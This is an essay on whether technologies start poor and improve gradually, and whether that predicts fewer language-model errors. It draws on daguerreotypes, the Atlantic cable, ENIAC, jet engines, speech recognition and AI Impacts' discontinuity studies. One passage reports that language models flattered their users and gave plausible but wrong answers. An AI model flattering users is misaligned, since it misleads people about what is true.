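# Do Technologies Improve Gradually from Barely Usable to Good, and Does That Predict Language Model Progress?

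## The claim, and the argument from past technologies to language models

Photography, electric light and the computer all began expensive and unreliable, with few uses, and became dependable over decades. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect language models to follow the same course. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Developers also build agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. Language models make mistakes, and sometimes they present false statements as fact, which researchers call hallucination. The expectation that such faults will fade relies heavily on the history of earlier technologies, so its support depends on how those technologies improved and whether language models are comparable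 to them.

At its core, a language model estimates how likely a piece of text is. "Hello, how are you?" is likely and "Hello, fnarg horses" is not, to use the example from *Language Models (LLMs)*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a web forum that often discusses AI. Given a question, the model can pick the answer most likely to follow it. That answer is often true, but this basic procedure doesn't guarantee it.

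### A camera at the Maya ruins

*ChatGPT is the Daguerreotype of AI*, an essay posted on LessWrong in 2025 or earlier by a former software engineer working in AI safety, opens with the story of an expedition to the Maya ruins. In 1841 John Lloyd Stephens, a lawyer and writer, and Frederick Catherwood, an architect and artist, set out on their second trip there. This time they took a daguerreotype camera, the earliest kind of photographic camera, introduced only two years before. The story was written from memory of a single book, so its smaller details may be wrong.

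Projecting an image onto a surface is the easy part of photography. A small hole in a box will do it, and a lens does it better. The surface also needs a coating that changes shade according to how much light hits it. The photographer must then stop the coating from reacting further, or daylight will wipe out the picture. This narrows the choice of chemicals a good deal.

The daguerreotype managed all of it, but it had many defects. The dark parts of the picture were bare silver, so the image looked right only under the right lighting. Anything that brushed the surface took the image off, and silver tarnishes, so the plate had to sit under glass, ideally sealed from the air. The pictures had no colour, and each exposure gave only one, with no easy way to make another. Stephens and Catherwood also had to spend a lot of time learning to use the fragile device, and then carry it through difficult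 country. It got smashed, but only after they had made several useful plates. They then copied the plates by drawing them by hand.

Drawing was very good by then. On the first expedition, in 1839 and 1840, Catherwood drew the carvings so accurately that modern scholars can read the Maya glyphs in the published engravings. An artist could use colour and erase a bad line. In harsh sun or rain, Catherwood could combine what he had seen at different moments into one clear image. Maya sculpture is so crowded that a snapshot often looks like a jumble. Catherwood studied each carving, then shaded the drawing to bring out the composition. He also had a camera lucida, a prism that let him see the scene superimposed on his paper and more or less trace it. The essay's author thinks the camera made no noticeable difference to the results and perhaps saved a little time.

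The author thought that new technologies commonly start out costly and useless, then become costly and perhaps useful, and only much later become indispensable. This happens partly because the new device has defects and partly because the old way is better than people remember. When the light bulb arrived, it was fragile, very hot and dependent on a source of electricity, while kerosene lamps were portable and adjustable and already had a fuel supply. Writing was of little use in a village of 200 people who could simply tell each other things.

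Language models struck the author the same way. Older ways of finding things out, such as web search, Wikipedia, forums and asking a person, worked extremely well, while language models hallucinated, flattered their users and used a lot of energy. Worst of all, their answers were usually plausible but slow to check, and about half of those the author managed to check were wrong. The author kept trying them anyway, expecting them to become useful, possibly within a week, and held that AI would "inevitably" improve as the camera had, unless it killed everyone first.

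### Rosenberg's thesis, and who applies it to AI

The economist Nathan Rosenberg of Stanford University had made the general point decades earlier, with more historical evidence. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), he wrote that new technologies usually arrive "in a very primitive condition" and that their eventual uses depend on a long process of improvement.

Rosenberg's main example is the computer. Before 1950 the prevailing view, shared by the IBM president Thomas Watson, Sr., was that a few computers would probably satisfy world demand. Rosenberg thought this was nearly right for the computers of the time. The ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and had 18,000 vacuum tubes that all needed to work at the same time, so it was bound to fail often. People didn't foresee how much smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable computers would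 become. Rosenberg also cited surveys by the publisher McGraw-Hill which found that firms spent around 80% of their research and development money on improving existing products, which suggests that most innovation consists of improving things that already work to some degree.

Two additions make the thesis more useful. First, a technology may have to wait for a different one. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first saw no point in patenting the laser, and Rosenberg noted that it was indeed of little use to telephony without optical fibre. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, in 1988, carried 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best cable of 1966. Second, a new rival spurs improvements in the old technology, as Rosenberg said in a 1994 talk covered in Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing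 new technology, economist says*. Wooden sailing ships improved most after iron steamships appeared, and gas lamps improved most after the light bulb. A new technology can therefore improve steadily for years and still be behind the old one.

Rosenberg called his cases anecdotal and said that he had picked them for their importance. He also wrote that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. So his thesis describes what successful technologies looked like when they were young, but it can't be used to predict which young technologies will succeed. Rosenberg was pessimistic about such predictions. His paper is mainly about how informed people badly misjudged inventions that already worked, and he did not expect the people who came after them to do much better.

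Writers who apply the idea to AI tend to be more confident. *ChatGPT is our Wright Brothers moment*, a LessWrong post by an engineer, compares ChatGPT to the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane. That aeroplane could make only short hops close to the ground, and its pilot was uncomfortable and had no protection in a crash. Within two decades aircraft were a decisive advantage in war, and a century later there were the Airbus A380 and the Boeing 747. The engineer takes it for granted that AI will improve in the same way and asks only what people should build in the meantime.

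### The argument in steps

Put as an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. The first versions of a technology are poor.
2. The technology then improves gradually.
3. The improvement ends in something good.
4. Language models are an early version of such a technology.
5. So the present faults of language models will fade over time.

The four premises are separate claims about the world, and any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

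If first versions are often decent, technologies could still improve gradually and end up excellent, and language models could still be among them. But serious faults would then be unusual in a young technology, and its youth would no longer explain them. One of Rosenberg's own cases does not fit well with the idea that technologies start out barely usable. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a gas turbine, the basis of the jet engine, would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against slightly over one pound for existing engines, and judged it impractical for aircraft. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. At least on weight, an early working version was already better than the mature technology.

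If progress instead comes in jumps, with long flat stretches between them, the faults might still disappear eventually. But nobody could use the recent trend to predict when, and a few years without progress would be weak evidence about the next few.

Gradual improvement can also stop before a technology is good enough for a given purpose. A performance metric is a number that tracks a technology's progress, such as cost, speed or failure rate. A usability threshold is the level of performance at which the technology becomes worth using for a given purpose. One technology has many thresholds, since a tool good enough for drafting a letter may be nowhere near good enough for prescribing a drug. Technologies often follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off near some limit. If that limit is below the threshold for a purpose, the technology never becomes good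 enough for it, however smoothly it improved.

The trouble is that the limit is hard to see from below. LessWrong's *Technological Forecasting*, another of the forum's reference entries, contains the warning that an exponential curve looks the same as the early part of a logistic curve, the standard mathematical form of an S-curve. The logistic curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

where $P$ is performance at time $t$, $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets the speed and $t_0$ is the moment when performance reaches half the ceiling. Its proportional growth rate at any moment is $k(1 - P/L)$. When performance stands at 5% of the ceiling, growth still runs at 95% of the pure exponential rate, a shortfall that would vanish in the noise of most real measurements. Someone plotting the data at that stage could not tell a technology with a twentyfold improvement left in it from one with no ceiling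 at all. Aviation may show the later stage. A commenter on the Wright brothers post pointed out that the 747, one of its "modern marvels", first flew in 1969, only 66 years after the Wrights.

The argument also assumes that language models are like these past technologies. Generalisations about cameras and aeroplanes could all be true and still not apply to language models, if the models' errors come from the way they work and refinement doesn't change that. Calling language models "early" needs defending too. The engineer who made the Wright comparison granted that capable language models and a great deal of AI research came before ChatGPT, which makes ChatGPT an odd counterpart to the first flight.

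The argument also depends on what counts as the same technology. The daguerreotype never became good, though photography as a whole did. The photography that spread across the world used negatives, from which a photographer can print any number of copies, and a daguerreotype has no negative. If language models are to AI what the daguerreotype was to photography, AI may become dependable through a quite different kind of system while language models keep their faults. The essay's title fits this reading, since it pairs ChatGPT with the daguerreotype and AI with photography as a whole.

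Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because a technology can become good overall and keep a particular fault. Photography is an example, though the essay uses it for another purpose. Photographs of a forest that looked stunning to the hiker tend to show a flat noise of leaves, and snapshots of Maya carvings tend to come out as a jumble. Catherwood could solve that problem with a pencil in 1841, but an ordinary camera still does not. People found photographs useful enough to accept this fault. Whether users could also accept hallucination depends on what they want the answers for.

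### Can something so widely used be a daguerreotype?

Readers of *ChatGPT is the Daguerreotype of AI* objected that ChatGPT was already far past that stage. One had relied on language models for years and found that asking a quick question and a follow-up was much faster than combing through search results. This reader thought that everything from GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT) onwards was closer to modern photography. Another pointed out that a million people used ChatGPT within five days of its release, and that hundreds of millions were using it by the time of the essay. This second reader thought the daguerreotype was comically flawed in a way that ChatGPT was not, and that a better comparison was the typewriter, a promising first version of what became the word processor.

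In the essay, the author had already anticipated the point about the number of users. Software spreads over the internet at almost no cost, so mass use is weaker evidence of usefulness than it would be for a camera. The online word game Wordle also spread quickly. People like to play with new things, and many will pay $20 a month to play with the forerunner of something they expect to change the world. The daguerreotype had enthusiasts too, and Stephens and Catherwood were far from the first to buy one. The author conceded that language models clearly seemed to help software engineers, and guessed that daguerreotypes also had some small immediate use.

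In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the optimistic conclusion outright. He cited surveys in which use at work had stalled or fallen, including one in which it fell from 46% of Americans in June to 37% in September. But if use is weak evidence, a drop shows as little about where the technology will end up as the early rush did. The typewriter comparison doesn't settle much either. It gives a reason to doubt that the first version was so poor, but leaves open whether the remaining faults will go away.

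By late 2026 language models are clearly useful, and have even solved open problems in mathematics, so the question now is whether they will become dependable. The daguerreotype story blurs the distinction between capability and reliability. Capability is the hardest thing a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does what it is able to do, and how limited the harm is when it fails. A system that solves a certain task three times in five is capable of the task but unreliable at it. This hardly matters to a user who can recognise a right answer at a glance, because three independent attempts will produce at least one right answer about 94% of the time. But a user who needs hours of checking to tell right from wrong, which was the essay's complaint, gets a wrong answer two times in five without knowing when. A new version that can solve harder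 problems does not help that user until failures become rarer or easier to spot.

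## Were first versions usually poor?

The first premise is almost trivially true if it means only that first versions are worse than later ones. Engineers keep the changes that help and drop those that don't, so a technology that stays in use for decades almost always gets better. That would be true even if every first version had been excellent, so it gives no reason to expect serious faults in a young technology. To give such a reason, the premise must claim that first versions are too poor for practical use, or at least worse than whatever people used before.

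"First version" is vague too. It can mean the first demonstration that something is possible, or the first product sold or put into regular service. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but the first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane began in January 1914, with a flying boat that took one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay in Florida. Inventors fix many of the worst faults between demonstration and product, often out of public sight, so the stronger claim should fit demonstrations better than products.

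### Korzekwa's pattern

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), Rick Korzekwa claimed that the first version of a new device or capability is "almost always terrible". Korzekwa had spent part of the previous few years studying the history of technology at AI Impacts, a research group that looks to such history for clues about AI. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a short message and soon failed. The first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic nonstop took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin made too little to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

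Most of these examples are demonstrations, as one would expect, because Korzekwa defines an "advancement" as a single event in which someone demonstrates a new capability or a device that works on a new principle. Some aren't even first versions of a technology. Aeroplanes were already 16 years old when a converted bomber made the first non-stop crossing in June 1919, and a US Navy flying boat had crossed in stages a few weeks earlier. The bomber's crew only just made it across. First successes should be narrow like this whenever a technology improves in small steps, because a machine that can barely make the crossing will usually come before one that makes it easily.

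Korzekwa attributes this to trade-offs, since each change to a design improves a few qualities, often while making others worse. Builders who want a bomber to cross an ocean have to prioritize range and give up other useful qualities, such as the ability to carry bombs. A competitor who insists on keeping everything has a harder problem and will probably finish later. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser by making such trade-offs, while his rivals worked on designs that had clearer practical value but were much harder to get right. Builders also learn things from the crude version that they need to know to make the practical one.

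If this is correct, a first version should be good at what its builders aimed for and bad at what they neglected. This description is more useful than "terrible" because we can use it to predict where the faults will be.

The evidence is weak, as Korzekwa acknowledged, and the post was meant to present the claims rather than prove them. The sample came mostly from a list of suspected discontinuities, meaning single advances worth many years of earlier progress. Members of the public suggested many of them, and the group then favoured those with a clear measure of progress. A technology that built up slowly, with no obvious first version, was less likely to be on the list.

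Korzekwa also gave a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the post's four patterns was mostly wrong. If the patterns were independent and equally doubtful, each would have about a 16% chance of being mostly wrong, since $1 - 0.84^4 \approx 0.5$. Korzekwa called two of the others less robust, so the chance for this one was presumably lower. Korzekwa thought new evidence would most likely narrow the range of technologies the patterns apply to.

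### The Atlantic telegraph cable

The 1858 cable was a commercial product from the start, and the Atlantic Telegraph Company sold shares in the project by forecasting returns of more than 40% a year. Haste caused many of the cable's problems, according to *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*. The company gave itself ten months to design, make, lay and open a cable nearly 2,000 miles long, more than six times the length of any before it. It raised £350,000, but the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel reportedly thought doing the job properly would cost about £2 million, which was close to the eventual total.

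The cable was also too thin. William Thomson, the physicist later known as Lord Kelvin, and Charles Bright, the chief engineer, wanted a copper core of 392 pounds per nautical mile. The company settled for 107, as Marsh recounts in *The First Transatlantic Telegraph Cable Was a Bold, Beautiful Failure* (2019). No one checked the copper's conductivity until Thomson found that wire from one maker conducted nearly twice as well as wire from another. By the time the company acted on this, the manufacturers had made 2,500 miles of cable. For the extra length the company ordered later, the maker tested every coil of wire. Testing raised the price from £40 to £42 a mile and produced a core 28 to 30% more conductive than untested wire.

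Five attempts to lay the Atlantic telegraph cable failed before the sixth succeeded, on 5 August 1858. The receiving equipment then failed. Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon turned company electrician, had designed relays to record the signals, but the longest complete word they picked up in Ireland was "be". The operators switched to Thomson's mirror galvanometer, which showed tiny currents by moving a reflected spot of light. The first readable words from Newfoundland were "Repeat, please." Whitehouse had also driven the cable with induction coils that produced thousands of volts, which probably worsened existing faults in the insulation. By early September the cable had effectively stopped working.

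The first Atlantic cable's most famous failing, its slowness, is exaggerated. Popular accounts often mention that Queen Victoria's greeting of just under 100 words took about 16 hours to send. But a repair crew interrupted the transmission while looking for a fault near the Irish shore, and the sending itself took far less time. Even 16 hours would have beaten a steamship, which took about ten days. On 31 August the British government used the cable to tell two regiments in Canada not to sail, and those two messages saved about £50,000, a seventh of what the company had raised. So the cable was good at the one thing its builders wanted, getting a short message across quickly, but it carried very few messages and didn't last.

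The next cable was stronger, and engineers tested it during manufacture and on board ship, according to the IET's history *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cables 1865-1866*. It snapped in 1865, when the ship laying it, the *Great Eastern*, was two days from Newfoundland. In 1866 the ship laid another cable and then recovered the lost one, which made two working lines. Both broke over the next two years, but engineers could now find and repair the faults. Lasting service began eight years after the first message.

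The new cables carried six to eight words a minute, and long cables reached 40 by 1898, according to Atlantic Cable's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity*. Price improved last. PBS's *How the Early Cable Was Used* gives the opening rate as ten dollars a word with a ten-word minimum, so the shortest message cost about ten weeks' pay for a skilled workman. The cable ran at 5% of its capacity for three months of 1867. The company halved the price, and rates fell further once other companies laid their own cables.

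### ENIAC

ENIAC, a room-sized computer with 18,000 vacuum tubes, was not a poor first version if "poor" means slower than the methods before it. It was built to calculate tables that told US Army gunners how to aim. In *The ENIAC Story*, Weik (1961) reports that calculating one 60-second flight of a shell took a skilled person with a desk calculator about 20 hours, a mechanical device called the differential analyser 15 minutes, and ENIAC 30 seconds.

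The original ENIAC was much worse in other ways. To give it a new problem, its staff had to replug cables and reset switches, which took weeks of checking. In two 40-hour weeks, one person could have calculated four trajectories by hand, and the differential analyser could have calculated 320. ENIAC was therefore worth setting up only for long runs of similar calculations, which firing tables required.

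ENIAC also broke down often. The Army moved it to Maryland in 1947, and Weik described the first years there as difficult, with long down times and short error-free periods. The Computer History Museum's *ENIAC tube change* gives the loss rate as roughly one tube every day or two. The individual tubes were very reliable, since one failure every two days among 18,000 tubes means that any given socket needed a new tube about once a century. But a machine that stops when any of its $n$ parts fails has a failure rate of $n\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the average failure rate per part, so a machine with enough parts can be unreliable even if each part is very good.

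ENIAC's engineers had already done better than the sceptics predicted. The University of Pennsylvania's *J. Presper Eckert* explains that tubes usually fail early or late in life, so Eckert, the chief engineer, used only tubes that had already run for a while. He also ran them at about a quarter of their normal voltage, which kept them cooler and made them last longer. Later the maintenance team learned to find and replace a dead tube in 15 minutes, and in 1948 the Army installed a way of programming the machine that left most of the cables in place.

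Weik wrote that ENIAC's operating difficulties were down to a minimum by February 1949, three years after its public dedication. From then on it ran without trouble for about 100 hours a week, or 60% of the time, which its users considered good. They shut it down in 1955 because newer computers cost far less to run. Computers in general took much longer to become cheap and easy to use, and few people could own one until the late 1970s.

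### The jet engine and the airliner

The 1940 committee that judged the gas turbine too heavy for aircraft did not dismiss the technology altogether, although it is often cited, including by Rosenberg, as an example of experts getting a new technology wrong. Its main subject was ships, as the title of the National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940) shows. Simpson and Sawyer, both US Navy commanders, wrote in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* (1950) that the Navy asked for the study after one of its officers sent back a very enthusiastic report on Swiss turbines, and that the committee recommended a programme to build and test a gas turbine. Rosenberg's figures may well be right, since an engine can be too heavy for an aeroplane and still suit a ship.

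The first jet engines fit Korzekwa's explanation well. Hans von Ohain joined the German aircraft maker Heinkel in 1936, and its sceptical engineers decided to start with a simple sheet-metal demonstration engine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*. Heinkel flew a jet aeroplane in August 1939. By 1944 Germany had jet fighters in combat that were faster than any piston-engined rival, but their engines lasted about 25 hours at best. The designers had sacrificed engine life for speed and low weight.

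By 1950 aircraft turbines lasted about 500 hours. Simpson and Sawyer noted that this was acceptable for aircraft but not for ships or locomotives, which already had engines that worked well. They also complained that exaggerated publicity had turned many engineers against the gas turbine.

Simpson and Sawyer solved this by finding a use that suited a short-lived engine. Wartime records showed that warships used the top 70% of their power for less than 1% of their operating life, so they proposed keeping steam for cruising and adding light turbines for the rare bursts of speed. Used that way, a turbine that still lasted only 500 hours would be enough for at least 50,000 hours of the ship's operation.

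Airlines needed more than the early jets offered. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, but its operators grounded it in 1954 after metal fatigue caused two Comets to break up in flight. Lasting jet service across the Atlantic began in 1958, 19 years after the first flight of Heinkel's jet.

Even then, flying was dangerous by today's standards. Boeing's accident statistics show about 40 fatal accidents per million departures for US jet airliners in 1959, when few jets were in service. Ten years later the rate was below two, and by the 2010s it was around 0.1. Airliners have become many times safer since the 1960s, though they fly no faster.

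Whether the 1959 rate was good enough depended on how often someone flew. At that rate, a passenger who took ten flights a year for 40 years would have had a 1.6% chance of being on a flight that had a fatal accident. A pilot who made 500 flights a year for 30 years would have had a chance of about 45%. At today's rate the pilot's chance is about 0.15%. People who agreed on an aeroplane's failure rate could therefore reasonably have disagreed about whether it was safe.

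### Speech recognition

The first automatic speech recogniser worked well, but only on a narrow task. In 1952, engineers at Bell Labs built Audrey, which recognised spoken digits. Once adjusted for a speaker, it got well over 90% of that speaker's digits right. It could recognise only those ten words, so it couldn't be used for dictation.

Researchers then took on harder speech, and error rates went up. The usual measure is the word error rate,

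$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of words the system gets wrong, $D$ the number it leaves out, $I$ the number it adds, and $N$ the number of words actually spoken. In the mid-1990s good systems had a word error rate above 40% on recordings of ordinary telephone conversations. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported 5.9% on a standard set of such recordings, about the same as professional transcribers. Someone who looked only at the percentages, without the tasks behind them, would conclude that the technology got worse for 40 years and then recovered.

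Even a system that matched professionals on a test did not work equally well for everyone. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University tested five leading commercial systems on interviews and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition systems had first handled a limited vocabulary, then free conversation, but nearly 70 years after Audrey they still did not perform consistently across speakers.

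Audrey was limited in a different way from the cable and ENIAC. The cable and ENIAC were built to do their full jobs from the start and did them unreliably, while Audrey was fairly reliable because its makers had kept its job small. Critics could fairly call all three primitive, but the machines needed different kinds of improvement.

### First versions that were good enough

Korzekwa's exception to the pattern is the nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project tested its first device in July 1945, and within a month two bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Korzekwa attributes this to the project's need for a usable weapon quickly and in secret, and to the extreme scarcity of its materials, which led its engineers to solve many of the practical problems before they tested anything. Without those pressures, Korzekwa thought, they would probably have first built a test device that was useless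 as a weapon.

Physics may explain at least as much. Uranium won't explode below a certain mass, and a kilogram of it that fissions completely releases well over ten million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. An early bomb could therefore waste nearly all of its fuel and still be devastating. Only about one of the 64 kilograms of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb underwent fission. The bomb was crude by later standards, but it was so much more powerful than conventional bombs that this hardly mattered. A large physical advantage isn't always enough, though. The first laser was not much use, even though lasers had an enormous advantage over other sources of light.

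The money spent before first use also affected how well first versions worked. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and its scientists could test components for years. The Atlantic Telegraph Company also tried to go straight to a practical version, but with about a sixth of the money Brunel thought it needed and less than a year to finish. A project can skip the crude version only if it can learn the same lessons another way. Korzekwa similarly argued that a multi-billion-dollar state effort in AI might produce a first version that was already dangerous or of great strategic value. AI companies now spend that much before a release, so they are closer to the Manhattan Project than to Maiman's laser, at least on cost. But they can also release a model, see what goes wrong and train another, so they have less reason to get everything right the first time.

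X-ray imaging needed no such investment, because many physics laboratories already had the necessary tubes. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered the rays in November 1895 and announced them at the end of December. By February 1896, doctors in several countries were using them to look at broken bones and to find needles and bullets. Exposures could take 20 minutes, and the rays burned patients and operators, some of whom later died of cancer. Safety improved last, and took decades. But even a blurred picture was a great help, because surgeons previously had to cut a living patient open to see a bullet inside.

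Later kinds of medical imaging were slower to become useful. Rosenberg noted that with CAT scanners, magnetic resonance imaging and echocardiography (heart ultrasound), doctors often needed much more research before they could make reliable diagnoses from the images. Positron emission tomography, which measures processes in the body such as how tissue responds to a drug, still had this problem in 1996. The machines produced good images before doctors knew how to interpret them. Röntgen's X-rays were easier to interpret because surgeons already knew what bones looked like and could check the pictures against what they found when they operated.

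Whether the first version of insulin was poor depends on which version counts as the first. On 11 January 1922 doctors in Toronto injected a pancreatic extract into Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old boy who was dying of diabetes. It did little for his blood sugar and caused an abscess. The biochemist James Collip purified the extract, and a second course of injections, begun 12 days after the first, worked. By the end of 1923 the American drug company Eli Lilly was selling insulin widely. Korzekwa's pattern fits the first extract tested in a patient but not the first product. Patients using the product still needed several injections a day, and too much could send them into a coma, but the only other treatment was a starvation diet that at best delayed death.

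Penicillin had a similar advantage for patients whose infections no other drug could cure. The first, a policeman whom doctors in Oxford treated in 1941, began to recover but died after the supply ran out. The 1858 cable had no real competitor for urgent messages either, but it stopped working within weeks. So the lack of a good alternative makes a poor first version worth using only if there is enough of it and it keeps working.

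Early X-rays and insulin had faults as bad as those of many inventions that people remember as failures. They were still useful, mainly because the alternatives were worse, so patients accepted them. Language models, by contrast, arrived when people already had good ways of finding things out. When a good alternative is easily available, a fault that a diabetic in 1923 would have gladly accepted can make a tool not worth using.

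## Is improvement gradual, or does it come in jumps?

The second premise of the argument from past technologies is that technologies usually get a little better every year. People who expect this can put up with a poor tool more easily. Whether past technologies did improve gradually depends on which of at least three things "gradual" means.

Gradual improvement can mean that no single advance makes up much of the progress on some performance metric, that progress keeps to its earlier pace, or that a technology becomes useful little by little, so that people have time to get used to it. The *Great Eastern*, the ship that laid the Atlantic cable of 1866, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. But its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years, so the jump in size brought hardly any gain in usefulness. Conversely, steamships improved over many decades, but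 Japan had kept out nearly all Western ships, so the change was sudden for people near Edo who saw an American squadron arrive in 1853.

### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts, Korzekwa's research group, spent several years looking for discontinuities in the history of technology. The size of a step means little without knowing how fast things were moving before it, so the group converted each step into years of earlier progress. If a metric had been rising by a steady amount $r$ each year, the size of the jump in years is

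$$D = \frac{P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{last}}}{r} - \Delta t$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ is the new record, $P_{\text{last}}$ is the previous one, and $\Delta t$ is the number of years between them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) has a worked example. Suppose the last record was 600 units, five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new device reaches 800 units. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. For a metric that grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms.

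The group counted a jump of more than 100 years as large. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the new record clearly broke with the earlier trend. When the old data were sparse or erratic, a point could land far from the best-fitting line without being very surprising.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarised the results for 37 trends (38 in the final statistics). Ten events caused large, robust jumps. Another five caused robust jumps of ten to 100 years of progress, and 48 more caused jumps of at least ten years in trends too unclear to support firm conclusions. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but on average such jumps accounted for only 14% of a trend's total progress.

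Nuclear weapons are the most famous of the ten. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

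A technology can make one of the largest jumps on record and still be a poor first version. The Atlantic telegraph cable of 1858, also on the list, was a jump of 2,085 years in how fast people could send a 140-character message across the ocean, but it failed within weeks. Grace calculated that a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. That calculation probably understates the cable's speed, because it relies on the inflated figure of 16 hours for the Queen's greeting.

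These figures depend heavily on which curve the researcher fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing by a steady amount or a steady percentage each year. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing by a rising percentage, on a curve closer to a hyperbola. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Counting in years also makes jumps look big in slow fields and small in fast ones. Ships had sped up so slowly that almost any new way of sending messages would have been centuries ahead of the trend. In a field where performance doubles every two years, a 100-year jump would take 50 doublings at once, or about a quadrillionfold improvement. A tenfold improvement overnight would be remarkable in such a field, but it would count as less than seven years of progress. AI Impacts found no jump of more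 than ten years in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or from AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. Since both fields were moving quickly, that rules out only very large jumps.

AI Impacts also drew its cases mostly from about 90 suggested jumps, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

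Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a feature other than a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends had an average of 4.6 jumps each, counting the less clear ones, while the other 22 had 0.7. One rich or stubborn person can build a giant ship, as Brunel more or less did, but it is harder for one person to suddenly improve something a whole industry is competing to improve. So looking only at record-breaking machines will probably exaggerate how often useful progress comes in jumps.

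Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which other people had compiled for other reasons. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had included a jump. Nineteen seemed to have one, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had jumps that looked big.

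This count is rough, and Sempere suspected that a person interested in jumps would see too many of them. AI Impacts had measured eight of the same technologies, which allows a partial check. Sempere thought that seven of the eight had plausibly made a big jump, but AI Impacts found jumps in only three. If the same proportion held for all 12, about five of the 50 technologies (10%) would have a large and clear jump. Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the two projects suggest that large jumps are unusual, though not extremely rare.

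### Steps and waits

Marketing researchers have found that improvement is much jumpier than this. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005) followed 14 technologies in four markets and rejected the idea that each improves along a single S-curve. Performance tended to stand still for long periods and then improve sharply. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer monitors and car batteries. Its data covered 804 technology-years, counting each year that a technology was observed as one. For each technology, it recorded the best performance of any product on sale, using the quality that mattered most to buyers, such as light produced per watt for lamps.

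Their model, called Step And Wait, treats progress as a staircase. One part predicts how big the next improvement will be, and the other predicts how long it will take to come. Both forecasts combine the technology's own history with the histories of the others. Leaving out adjustments for outside factors, the predicted size of the next step is

$$\hat{J} = \frac{M\,(b + J_1 + J_2 + \dots + J_n)}{Mn + a - 1}$$

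where $J_1$ to $J_n$ are the technology's past steps on a logarithmic scale, and $M$, $a$ and $b$ are numbers estimated from the whole sample. A brand-new technology has no past steps, so $n$ is zero and the forecast is $Mb/(a-1)$, the typical step across all the technologies. As steps accumulate, the forecast moves towards the technology's own average. The formula for waiting times has the same form.

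The results vary widely between technologies. In the model, the ordinary incandescent bulb improved by an average of about 12% per step, with nearly 20 years between steps. Magnetic storage, such as hard disks, improved by about 42% every 15 months. For 20 of the 25 technologies, the average wait between steps was more than three years. If these technologies are at all typical, a few years without improvement are weak evidence that a technology has stopped improving.

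To test the Step And Wait model, Sood and colleagues hid the last five years of each technology's record and tried to predict them. They compared the model with several smooth curves, including an exponential and three kinds of S-curve. Without outside factors, Step And Wait had a median error of 0.20 on the logarithmic scale, or about 22%. The S-curves had errors of 0.27 to 0.31, and the exponential had 0.45. A forecast of no change had an error of 0.24, lower than every smooth curve's.

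Sood and colleagues then gave most of the models extra information, such as when each technology was introduced and how many rivals it had. Step And Wait's error fell to 0.13, compared with 0.30 for the best of the other models. But when they measured errors as a percentage of the performance figure, Step And Wait only tied with the exponential and two of the S-curves. It was also the most accurate model for only ten of the 25 technologies. The staircase describes improvement over five years better than the S-curve does, but how much better depends on how the error is measured.

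The staircase pattern comes partly from how Sood and colleagues recorded performance. They tracked the best product on sale, so the record stays flat between releases even if engineers make progress in the laboratory every week. They also counted any improvement, however small, as a step. Some technologies went 10 or 20 years between steps, so "no change" will often be a good guess for the next five years.

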